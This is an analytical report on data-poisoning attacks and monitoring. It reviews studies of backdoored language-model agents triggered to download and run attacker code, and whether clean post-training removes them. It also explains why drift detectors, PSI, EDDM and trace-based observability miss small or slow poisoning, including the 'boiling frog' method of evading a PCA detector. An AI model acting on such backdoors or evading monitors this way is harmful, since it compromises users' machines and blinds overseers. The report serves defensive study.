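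Earlier evidence was mixed. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested four kinds of backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three survived post-training, making the model produce gibberish, reveal its prompt or change its stated beliefs. The fourth, which was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

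### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested both whether a backdoor survives and whether it can produce a more dangerous behaviour. They aimed to poison an agent, a language model that acts on a computer instead of only writing text, so that a trigger would make it issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program at any time, and so choose what to do with the victim's machine long after the model's release.

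The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the architecture of Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through fine-tuning on about 140,000 examples, preference training on safety comparisons, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

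They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a string of unusual characters that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. An employee of that company could activate the backdoor by asking for help with a file, without the attacker doing anything more.

They also wrote the poisoned documents in two ways. Some were imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the malicious command. Others were ordinary-looking technical texts that stated as fact that the trigger called for the command. The factual texts worked much better. With the 4-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, they succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 3.2% for the transcripts. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chat examples can overwrite an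 imitated response but leave a learned fact in place. The factual texts are also harder to filter out, because a false sentence in a technical note is harder to recognise than a fake transcript.

The table shows the results for the factual texts at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all the clean post-training. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Model size | Trigger | Success in any of 32 attempts | Success in a single attempt |
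|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Unusual string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Unusual string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Unusual string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Company file path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Company file path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Company file path | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the malicious command appeared at least once in 32 attempts. The researchers counted this way because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The success rate for a single encounter, which is the usual definition of attack success rate, was 50.9%.

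Together, the two measures show that success depended heavily on the prompt. If every prompt with the unusual string had a 1.8% chance of success at each attempt, 32 independent attempts would produce at least one success for 44% of the prompts (1 − 0.982³² ≈ 0.44), but the actual figure was 10.5%. The successes must have been concentrated in a minority of prompts or training runs, so repeated attempts help an attacker less than the single-attempt figure suggests.

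Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was lower before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Developers who tested the pretrained model could therefore have underestimated the backdoor.

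The poison had no visible effect on the models' general ability. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The unpoisoned models never produced the malicious command. The poisoned agents never produced it in response to a set of ordinary command-line requests, and produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the researchers removed the unusual string from the test prompts.

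The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret because the researchers tested them on different tasks. The unusual string came with an unrelated request, such as listing recently changed files, so the agent had to depart from what the user wanted. The file paths came with requests to set up software, and downloading and running a program is a fairly natural response to those. The controls did not include the same set-up requests with another company's path, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name and how much on the kind of request.

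Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, success over 32 attempts ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%, so the finding that larger models were more vulnerable to this attack is fairly solid over the sizes tested. All three sizes were trained on the same text with the same poison, so poison count or rate can't explain the difference between sizes.

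### When clean training switches a backdoor off

In June 2026, four months before Hu and colleagues published their results, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues reported nearly the opposite in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor during fine-tuning and found that clean preference training reduced its success rate to nearly zero.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three sizes of Qwen3 on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of these refusals by adding a trigger phrase to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. Poisoning 90 of the refusals, or 2%, was enough for the fine-tuned model to comply with more than 90% of harmful requests containing the trigger.

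Then they applied one of two kinds of preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on such pairs, scores the model's answers. With clean data, both methods made the backdoor appear to vanish in all four models.

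Sanderson and colleagues argue that this training had only deactivated the backdoor. To test this, they poisoned the preference data as well. With PPO, poisoning only the fine-tuning data or only the preference data had almost no effect, but poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. That is good evidence that something remained from the first stage. The evidence from DPO is weaker, because poisoning the preference data alone could create a backdoor. In the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference data gave a success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference data gave 100%.

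These findings don't explain why clean preference training worked here but failed against the backdoored agents. The choice of data is not an obvious explanation, since both groups drew on the same public collection of safety preferences from Anthropic. How success was counted can't explain the difference either, because Hu's largest model still ran the command in half of all single attempts.

The most likely reason is that the comparisons reward a model for declining harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them but has little to do with a command issued while setting up software. The 2024 pretraining study fits this explanation, since only one of its four backdoors, the one for harmful requests, failed to survive. So does the simulated alignment by Souly and colleagues, which targeted the language switch and largely removed it.

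The stage and the amount of poison also differed. Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor after pretraining with at most a few hundred examples, while Hu and colleagues mixed about 500,000 documents into the pretraining text. An association learned in many contexts may be harder to remove. Separating these explanations would require planting both behaviours in the same model, at the same stage and with the same number of examples.

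*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adds a case in which clean training only partly removed a backdoor. An attacker backdoors a model and supplies it to developers, who train it into a programming agent, so this is model poisoning in Fendley's sense. Clean fine-tuning on programming tasks cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. Reinforcement learning afterwards left the rates at 20% and 8%. The change from 7% to 8% was one case in 100 tests, so it means little.

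Here a harmful command did fade during ordinary fine-tuning, although the data contained nothing designed to oppose it. The clean examples may have conflicted with the planted behaviour because both concerned programming. Clean post-training therefore offers some protection, but how much depends on what the attacker planted, which the developers don't know.

### Count or rate?

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents can teach language models of up to 13 billion parameters a behaviour that requires hardly any skill. The claim that 250 documents can poison a model of any size goes well beyond this evidence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model secretly send out data. Hu and colleagues have since tested small numbers of poisoned documents with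 a more demanding behaviour of their own.

Training on 250 poisoned documents produced no successes with the file-path trigger at any of the three model sizes, or with the unusual string at the two smaller sizes. But these documents were much shorter than those in the 2025 experiment, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000. A fairer comparison is with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which produced success rates between 0% and 1.4%, even with 32 attempts per prompt. The command-running backdoor therefore needs more poisoned data than the gibberish one.

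This larger requirement may or may not also be a fixed count. The next table gives the results for the unusual string after all post-training. Each row is one training run, which again counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds. The document count in the last row is calculated from the average length.

| Poisoned documents | Model size | Training tokens | Poison rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
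| 250 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.0003% | 0% |
| 250 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 2,500 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 50,000 | 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| about 500,000 | 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.1% | 20.0% |

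The number of documents alone does not explain the results, because one of the three runs with 50,000 documents was about 30 times as successful as the other two. The rate alone does not explain them either, because the run with the highest rate of the three was the least successful. Perhaps the rate matters, but the smallest model is too weak to retain the backdoor.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. In the main experiment, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on ten times as many poisoned documents, yet its three runs had success rates of only 0.3% to 9.4%, compared with 20.8% in the table. These figures conflict with the paper's statement that success rose with model size in every configuration. Differences of this size between single runs cannot show whether the count or the rate of poisoned documents matters.

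No results exist for the file-path trigger, the more dangerous of the two, between 2,500 and about 500,000 documents. The number an attacker would need could lie anywhere in that range.

How hard the attack is depends greatly on which explanation is right. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens. If a reliable command-running backdoor takes a fixed 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each, those documents would make up 0.001% of the training data. If it takes a fixed 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would need 50 million such documents. A determined group might manage to publish 500,000 documents, but 50 million would be far harder to produce and to hide from filters that remove near-duplicates.

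Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They are extrapolating from 4 billion parameters to models orders of magnitude larger. They also note that many developers now add a phase of training on selected high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and nobody knows how that phase would affect a backdoor.

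The behaviour Hu and colleagues planted was also simple, in that the agent had to reproduce one memorised command. Fendley and colleagues would class this as a "concrete" task, as opposed to a "meta-task", in which the output only has to fit a general description, such as containing an insult. Inserting a different, well-hidden flaw into every program an agent wrote would be a much harder meta-task. Hu and colleagues did not test whether pretraining poison can durably plant such a behaviour, and neither their results nor the 250-document experiment can be used to estimate how many examples it would take.

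## What do observability tools measure, and which attacks do they catch?

A fraud classifier poisoned with 200 payments runs on the same servers and responds as quickly as before. To detect the poisoning, its operators have to examine the data going in, the decisions coming out, or the correct answers once they arrive. The payments company could do all three, but some checks are possible before training starts and others only two months after a decision.

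### From incoming data to late labels

The earliest checks concern data quality. A schema lists the columns a table should have and the type of value in each, so software can reject a file in which country codes have turned into dates. Other rules limit the share of missing values or the range of permitted values, for example by requiring amounts to be above zero. These checks catch broken exports and careless tampering, but not a criminal who poisons the data by making real payments, because every row he adds has the right columns and plausible values.

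Input-drift statistics compare whole distributions. A single payment of €900 is unremarkable, but the company would want to know if the share of payments between €800 and €1,000 doubled in a week. Comparing live payments with the training data shows whether the model is working on unfamiliar inputs. To find rows added to the training data, the company should instead compare the new training table with last month's before it trains the model.

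Once the model is running, the company can track its outputs, such as the share of payments it blocks. This requires no labels and reveals a large change quickly. A classifier that blocks 0.3% of payments blocks about 42 an hour at the company's volume. If a poisoned update raised the share to 3%, the number would jump to more than 400. But a real wave of fraud could cause the same jump, so the count alone isn't enough to identify poisoning.

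Ground-truth labels let the company calculate precision and recall. But they arrive up to 60 days late, and for blocked payments they may never arrive, since a customer can't dispute a charge that never appeared on his statement. To get the missing labels, some operators let through a small random sample of the payments they would otherwise block and accept the resulting fraud.

### Traces and automated scores for language models

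Chatbot operators rely more on records of each request, because a chatbot's answer has no equivalent of a fraud report to confirm or refute it. OpenTelemetry publishes conventions for these records so that tools from different vendors use the same fields. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to a model (a span is one step in a trace). Each record must include the type of operation and the provider. The conventions also recommend recording which model answered, the number of input and output tokens, and why the model stopped generating.

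Recording the text of prompts and answers is optional under the conventions, which include a warning that the text is likely to contain sensitive information. An operator who leaves this option off can see that an answer was 180 tokens long but can't read it. If poisoned fine-tuning data had taught the model to recommend a fraudulent website, that operator's trace would look normal.

Automated scoring can fill part of this gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record for evaluating an answer, with the name of the measure (such as relevance), a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. The evaluator is often a second language model. Operators can follow the average score and investigate if it drops after an update. But they will only learn about the qualities they chose to score, and an answer that recommends a fraudulent website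 may still be relevant.

The newer field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* also covers the documents a system retrieved and the tools it used. A record of a tool call can include its arguments, so it could preserve a malicious command that an agent ran. For each retrieved document, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score. These help an investigator identify which documents influenced an answer, but the identifier may stay the same when someone rewrites the document. No field identifies the data used to train the model. OpenTelemetry marks both earlier documents as in development and has since moved the fields to a separate repository.

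### The population stability index

Banks have long monitored their credit-scoring models with the population stability index (PSI), which measures how far a distribution has moved from an earlier one. To calculate it, an analyst divides the values into bins and compares the share of the data in each:

PSI = Σ (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

The sum runs over all bins. The expected shares come from the reference data, usually the data used to build the model. A bin whose share hasn't changed adds zero, and any change adds a positive amount, because the two factors have the same sign.

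By convention, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.10 calls for no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean that the model needs rebuilding. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and these levels to a 1994 work by Lewis, who used the levels in an example. Lewis did not derive them from a tolerable rate of false alarms, and Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, criticised using them without considering error rates. Software makers don't all use the same levels, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* treats 0.2 as severe.

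Suppose the payments company sorts last month's payments by amount into ten bins, each with 10% of the total. Someone then injects rows into the new training table, all in one bin, and they make up 25% of the data. The genuine 75% is spread evenly, so nine bins fall to 7.5% and the tenth rises to 32.5%:

9 × (0.075 − 0.1) × ln(0.075 / 0.1) + (0.325 − 0.1) × ln(0.325 / 0.1) ≈ 0.065 + 0.265 = 0.33

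This is above 0.25, so an alert fires. If the injected rows make up only 1% of the data, nine bins fall to 9.9% and the tenth rises to 10.9%:

9 × (0.099 − 0.1) × ln(0.099 / 0.1) + (0.109 − 0.1) × ln(0.109 / 0.1) ≈ 0.0001 + 0.0008 = 0.0009

No alert fires, although 1% of a table of 10 million rows is 100,000 injected payments. For an injected share *f*, the same calculation gives

PSI = 0.9f × ln[(1 + 9f) / (1 − f)]

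The index reaches 0.10 when the injected rows make up about 12.5% of the data, and 0.25 at about 21%. For small shares it is close to 9f², where f is the injected fraction of the data, so injecting a tenth as many rows reduces the index to about a hundredth. If the attacker's payments have the same distribution of amounts as everyone else's, they won't change the index for amounts, however many there are.

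An alert can also mislead an operator about which dataset is poisoned, because swapping the actual and expected shares in the formula leaves the result unchanged. If the company trained on the poisoned table without checking it, a later comparison with clean live traffic would again produce 0.33. An operator could easily conclude that customers had changed their behaviour, when the training data was wrong.

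### Why sample size matters

The usual thresholds do not depend on sample size. Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples from a population that had not changed. With ten bins and 50 observations, the index still reached 0.25 in 24% of samples by chance. With 200 observations, it almost never did. According to Minitab's documentation, the index tends to increase with sample size, but in this simulation larger samples made high values less likely.

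The researchers also simulated a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1. With 500 observations, the measured index reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of samples, which they count as a failure to detect the change. This judgment is harsh, because an accurate measurement should be near 0.1, well below 0.25 but still high enough to call for an investigation under the customary levels.

A significance test is far more sensitive. If nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of observations approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose mean is the number of bins minus one, or 9 for ten bins. In the company's table of 10 million rows, the 1% injection gives about 8,700, which is too large to be chance. But 200 payments in one bin would add only about 0.04, so the test would miss an attack of that size.

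The test is so sensitive that it would alert the company every month, because customers' habits always change a little and with 10 million rows even a trivial change is statistically significant. Potgieter and colleagues therefore propose that operators first decide how large a change they can tolerate, such as five percentage points in any category, and then test whether the real change exceeds it. The 1% injection moves its bin by only 0.9 points, so it would again go unnoticed.

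### Watching the errors

Input statistics can't reveal that someone has changed only the labels, so some detectors monitor the model's errors. One of the best known is the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), which Baena-García and colleagues published in 2006. It counts the predictions between one error and the next. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) explains that the method assumes these gaps grow longer while conditions are stable, because the model is still learning. If the gaps become shorter, something has probably changed.

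Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, describe the calculation. After each error, the program updates the average gap *p* and its standard deviation σ and computes

(p + 2σ) / (p_max + 2σ_max)

The denominator is the highest value that p + 2σ has reached so far. If the ratio falls below 0.95, the program issues a warning and starts saving data. If it falls below 0.90, the program declares drift, resets the statistics and retrains the model on recent data.

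Suppose a classifier makes errors at random in 1% of its predictions. The average gap between errors is 100 predictions and the standard deviation is also about 100, so p + 2σ is about 300. The ratio falls below 0.90 when p + 2σ drops below 270, which corresponds to an average gap of 90 and an error rate of about 1.1%. A small but lasting rise in the error rate is therefore enough to push the ratio below 0.90.

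This sensitivity causes false alarms, which Khan and Sadaoui name as the method's main weakness. If the model makes few errors early on, the maximum is set too high, and the return to its usual error rate looks like a decline. The method also depends on ground truth, which arrives late at the payments company, so an alarm in August could concern payments from June. Retraining on recent data after an alarm is dangerous if that data is poisoned, and an attacker may even trigger the alarm to prompt the retraining.

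### How often does a drift alarm mean poisoning?

*Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) tested models that detect attacks in traffic from internet-connected devices and keep learning as new records arrive. It poisoned one public dataset either by changing labels at random or by adding noise of up to 10% of each feature's range without changing the labels. The experiment covered five learning algorithms at poison rates from 0 to 100%, with and without a defence. Of the three drift detectors tested, EDDM raised the most alarms.

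They then checked whether the alarms coincided with poisoned records. In the label-changing runs, none did. For the noise attack, they list six runs with at least one match. EDDM raised 32 alarms in those runs, and one alarm in each run coincided with a poisoned record. The other 26 did not, although some could have been delayed responses to earlier poisoning.

These figures are hard to interpret because the alarms matched poisoned records less often than chance would predict. In the run with the most alarms, 40% of the training records were poisoned, so 24 alarms at random positions should have hit about ten poisoned records, but only one did. When the researchers changed every label, every training record was poisoned, yet they still report no match. Their method of matching alarms to records must have missed something, but they don't describe it in enough detail to show what.

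With no poisoning, EDDM raised 13 alarms for the undefended versions of three of the algorithms. When the attack changed all the labels, the accuracy of these models fell from 94.2% to 5.8%, but EDDM raised only 10 alarms.

The published scores suggest that some models gave every record the same label. A model that always chose the more common of two labels would get the reported accuracy of 94.2% and the accompanying precision, while one that always chose the other label would have an accuracy of 5.8%. EDDM raised 13 alarms in each tabulated run that fits the first pattern and 10 in each that fits the second, whatever the attack or poison rate. Constant labelling would explain these counts, because a model that always gives the same label is wrong exactly where the other label occurs. The gaps between its errors, and therefore EDDM's alarms, depend only on the order of the records.

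EDDM also detects rises in the error rate, so it can miss a model that was inaccurate from the start. A minimum accuracy threshold would have flagged the models that scored 5.8%. Nwokoye and colleagues caution against treating drift as proof of poisoning. They used a single dataset and left comparisons across repeated runs to future work.

### What an operator would see

Together, the layers of monitoring can reveal several kinds of attack. The table shows what each attack might look like at the payments company and which harmless events could produce the same signs.

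| Attack | What the operator would see | Harmless event with similar signs |
|---|---|---|
| Mass label changes | The share of fraud in the training table drops, or labels change on payments more than 60 days old | Fraud really declines, or a backlog delays customers' complaints |
| Broad degradation | The share of blocked payments jumps after an update, and precision or recall later turns out to have fallen | A software fault, or a new kind of fraud |
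| Flood of similar records | The number of rows and the share in one bin rise sharply, with many near-duplicates | A sale at a large merchant |
| Unauthorised change to the dataset | The storage log shows an edit at an odd hour or from an unusual account, or the table no longer matches a saved copy | An engineer's urgent correction |

The first three signals are more likely to reveal a large attack than a small one. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million payments in the company's table are fraudulent, or 0.2%. If an intruder relabelled 10,000 of them as legitimate, the recorded share of fraud would halve, and someone would probably notice. If the intruder relabelled only 500, the share would fall to 0.195%, and ordinary month-to-month changes in fraud could easily hide the difference.

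The storage log records an edit whether it affects 500 rows or 10,000, so it could also expose the smaller attack if someone asks the data scientist whose account made the change. The log does not help against a criminal who poisons the data with real payments, because the company's own software adds those rows as usual.

Poisoning that broadly degrades a language model would lower its automated scores, and a duplicate check might reveal a large number of near-identical pages. A backdoor with a rare trigger can leave all of these signals unchanged.

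### What practitioners find difficult

Rao and colleagues' March 2026 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-4, shows that many organisations are far from having a complete monitoring set-up. About 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies attended its three workshops. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments by theme, and the team classified excerpts from 87 papers in the same way. The report is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails or how many attacks it misses.

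The report defines security monitoring, one of its six categories, as measuring where a system may be vulnerable to attack and misuse. Most of the signals in the table above would instead fall under functionality, because they show whether the system still works as intended. Engineers looking for faults may therefore be the first to see a sign of poisoning.

They may also lack a standard to judge it by. Participants wanted baselines for normal performance and agreed thresholds that would trigger a review. Some didn't know what their organisation planned to do when it detected an anomaly, or where to report strange model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Participants also lacked good ground truth, and logs are hard to combine in systems spread over many machines. An investigator might then see a suspicious answer but be unable to trace the request that led to it.

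The only barrier Rao and colleagues list specifically under security is deceptive behaviour, meaning that a model may act differently when monitored. A backdoored model can cause a similar problem without recognising that it is being monitored.

Lack of access to training data may be the most serious obstacle to detecting poisoning. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Companies that buy access to a language model usually can't see its training data either.

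## Why can a poisoned model look healthy to its monitors?

An operator who can't see the training data has to judge a model by its behaviour, and a poisoned model can behave well almost all the time. Its harmful decisions may be too rare to noticeably change an average. The correct answers that would expose them may arrive after the operator has replaced the model. The data the operator uses for comparison may also be poisoned, or the attacker may have changed the data slowly enough to resemble ordinary drift. Fixing one of these problems often doesn't help with the others.

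### Ten payments in ten million

Suppose the payments company's classifier has a backdoor, and a criminal uses it for ten large payments in one month. Ten wrong decisions among 10 million lower the classifier's accuracy by 0.0001 percentage points. Recall is more sensitive because it counts only fraudulent payments. But if the classifier normally blocks 16,000 of 20,000 such payments, ten more misses lower its recall only from 80% to 79.96%, and chance alone can move that figure by several tenths of a point. Benchmarks for language models can also miss a backdoor, because their questions rarely contain the trigger. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained scored as well as clean ones.

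Individual records contain more detail than averages, but the company keeps only 1% of them in full. If it chooses them at random, the chance that it has recorded at least one of the ten payments is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or 9.6%

A single record is not much use, because an investigator needs at least two to notice that they have something in common.

| Triggered payments in the month | Chance of at least one full record | Chance of at least two |
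|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% |

Recording every request in full would not solve the problem, because nothing marks a triggered payment as suspicious. Its record contains an ordinary-looking delivery code, a low fraud score and a normal response time.

Customers' complaints are more revealing, but the company has to wait for them. Once the cardholders have disputed all ten charges, the company can search its payment history, which it keeps in full for training, and calculate the fraud rate for each delivery code. For the criminal's code the rate would be 100%, compared with 0.2% overall. This works well if the trigger is a single feature, but the search is much harder if the trigger is a combination. A set of 1,000 features forms 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three, and some of these will look suspicious by chance.

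### Two retrainings before the correction

If a criminal makes 300 small purchases with stolen cards on 10 June, all with his delivery code, and the classifier lets them through, the last complaints may not arrive until 9 August. If the company retrains on recent payments, the July model learns to classify these purchases as legitimate, and the August model learns the same from any still undisputed. The September model is the first to train on fully corrected labels. By then, the criminal has had two months to use the code for larger payments.

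That is the worst case. If 240 of the 300 cardholders have complained by 1 August, the August training table marks 240 purchases as fraud and only 60 as legitimate, so the code becomes a sign of fraud and the attack backfires. The criminal therefore needs victims who rarely read their statements, or a new batch of purchases every month. Training only on payments with final labels would avoid the problem.

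Labels in payment systems take 120 to 180 days to mature fully, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026). Until then, operators rely on proxies for accuracy that need no labels. Solozobov tested three kinds, which track the distribution of the model's scores, the distribution of its inputs, and its uncertainty about its predictions.

He used a public collection of 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent, and trained a simple classifier on the first 30 days. He then altered the next five 30-day periods in three ways and checked whether a combined score based on the proxies differed from its value on the unaltered data.

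| What Solozobov changed | Periods in which the score reacted |
|---|---|
| Noise added to three input features | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added to the inputs and some labels flipped | 5 of 5 |
| Fraud relabelled as legitimate, inputs untouched | 0 of 5 |

In the last case, recorded fraud fell to 0.2% in the final period, compared with 3.4% in the unaltered data, but every proxy reading stayed exactly the same. The proxies depend only on the inputs and on the outputs of a fixed model, and changing the labels affects neither, so no proxy of this kind can detect the change, however well it is designed.

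The perfect detection rates in the other two cases are less impressive than they look, because Solozobov compared each altered period with an unaltered copy of the same period, which a real operator doesn't have. The combined score also fell steadily on the unaltered data, from 0.751 to 0.294, mainly because it counts missing and ageing labels as a loss of evidence. It was higher in the first period with added noise (0.653) than on unaltered data a month later (0.607). The input statistics alone gave a much clearer signal, at about 13 to 15 against an alert level of 0.25. The study used one dataset and artificial changes.

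An operator who also watched the labels might have noticed the relabelling. A drop in recorded fraud from 3.4% to 0.2% is conspicuous, and a model retrained on those labels would probably produce much lower fraud scores. But recorded fraud is always low for recent months because complaints are still arriving, so the operator could attribute the drop to that delay.

Solozobov suggests that operators confirm some labels at intervals of less than 30 days instead of waiting for all of them to mature. He presents this as a hypothesis, and the 30-day limit comes from an assumption about how fast evidence goes out of date. Confirming a random sample would help detect large-scale relabelling but would do little against a small backdoor. If the payments company phoned 10,000 randomly chosen customers about their June payments, it would have about a 26% chance of reaching at least one victim of the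 300 purchases.

Another proxy that he describes but did not test compares two models' predictions on the same inputs. A classifier trained before June had no examples of the criminal's code in its training data, so it may give his payments a higher fraud score than the July model does. The comparison fails if both models were trained on the same poisoned data.

### When the reference data is poisoned

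*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out that existing drift detectors measure the difference between two distributions without analysing the content of the new records. If poison was in the reference data from the start and keeps arriving at the same rate, it creates no difference to measure. A criminal whose payments make up 1% of the training table and 1% of live traffic adds nothing to the population stability index. The same would be true if his share of both were 25%, and the index would rise only when he stopped.

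Poisoning can also contaminate the test data. Engineers often set aside a random tenth of the training table to test the finished model. If an intruder has relabelled 500 fraudulent payments in that table as legitimate, about 50 of them end up in the test set with the wrong label. The test counts blocking those 50 as an error, so a model that has learned to let such payments through has slightly higher measured accuracy than one that correctly blocks them.

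Comparing the data with an older copy helps if the copy predates the attack, but the company usually doesn't know when the attack began. Older copies also differ more from the current data for harmless reasons.

Detectors that learn what normal data looks like can respond to poison in less predictable ways. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) describes attacks on a malware classifier together with its drift detector. In most of the tests, the detector selects the 500 new files that differ most from the training data, and human analysts inspect these and block any malware. The most unusual files also enter the next training set. The attacker exploits this by submitting harmless programs that contain a trigger and are correctly labeled harmless. When the attacker later adds the trigger to malware, that malware must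 fool the classifier and stay out of the 500 files the analysts inspect.

Against the poisoned classifier alone, the attack succeeded between about 74% and 100% of the time, depending mainly on the strength of the trigger and the model used to design it. Much of this success came from the trigger itself, which the researchers designed to make malware look harmless. In its strongest form, it fooled even the unpoisoned classifier at least about 95% of the time. The effect of the poison is clearer with a weaker trigger that altered only 50 features of Android programs. Inserting 4,000 poisoned files raised that trigger's success rate from about 72% to 87%.

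When the drift detector was included, more poison sometimes made the attack less successful. One of the detectors uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the file from them. It judges a file by how far its numbers are from the average for its class. In a test on Windows programs, Yang and colleagues increased the poison from 100 files to 1,000. With a small autoencoder, which had eight numbers per file, the average distance between files with the trigger and the centre of the harmless class rose from 1.15 to 2.33. They explain that the small autoencoder had to spread the poisoned files out to tell them apart. With a larger autoencoder, which had 128 numbers per file, the distance fell from 0.229 to 0.148, so more poison made the trigger look more normal. On Android programs, the distance increased even with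 the larger autoencoder.

A learned detector may therefore separate poisoned data from the data it treats as normal, but this depends on network size and the type of data. The experiment also favoured the attacker in one respect, because every file added to the training set was his.

### Slow attacks and the gradual-or-abrupt rule

In May 2025 guidance, the NSA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK say that a gradual change is "more likely" to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack.

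One of the guidance's own examples of a cause of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres, doesn't fit this rule well because it would happen overnight. The guidance also recommends regularly retraining on the latest data to correct drift. An operator who mistakes slow poisoning for drift and follows this advice will train the next model on poisoned data.

Researchers had demonstrated slow poisoning 16 years earlier. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, studied a detector that watches an internet provider's network for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data varies most. In the researchers' data, from a network called Abilene, four such directions captured most of the variation in traffic. The detector treats these as normal and raises an alarm when

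‖y_a‖² > Q

where y_a is the part of the current traffic that the normal directions don't account for, and Q is a threshold.

The attacker first sends extra traffic along the route he plans to use later. This increases the variation on that route, so at the next retraining the detector shifts its normal directions towards it. When the real attack comes, more of its traffic counts as normal, so y_a is smaller and the total may stay below the threshold.

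The detector retrains every week and discards any traffic it has flagged as anomalous. If an attacker sent too much poisoned traffic at once, the detector would discard it. In the scheme that Rubinstein and colleagues call Boiling Frog, the attacker starts with a little extra traffic and adds more each week. Each retraining makes the detector tolerate slightly more, so the next increase can go unflagged.

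In preliminary experiments, the same group found that the detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data. When the attacker increased traffic on the links along their route by an average of 10%, the detector missed 24%. With the slow method, increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection.

Rubinstein and colleagues also built a more resistant detector. The original method maximises variance, which a few extreme values can strongly affect. Their version uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the middle one. Medians are less sensitive to extremes: in the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, replacing 100 with 1,000 raises the mean from 22 to 202 but leaves the median at 3. With this measure and a new alarm threshold, poisoning was much less effective, and the detector performed about as well as the original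 on unpoisoned data.

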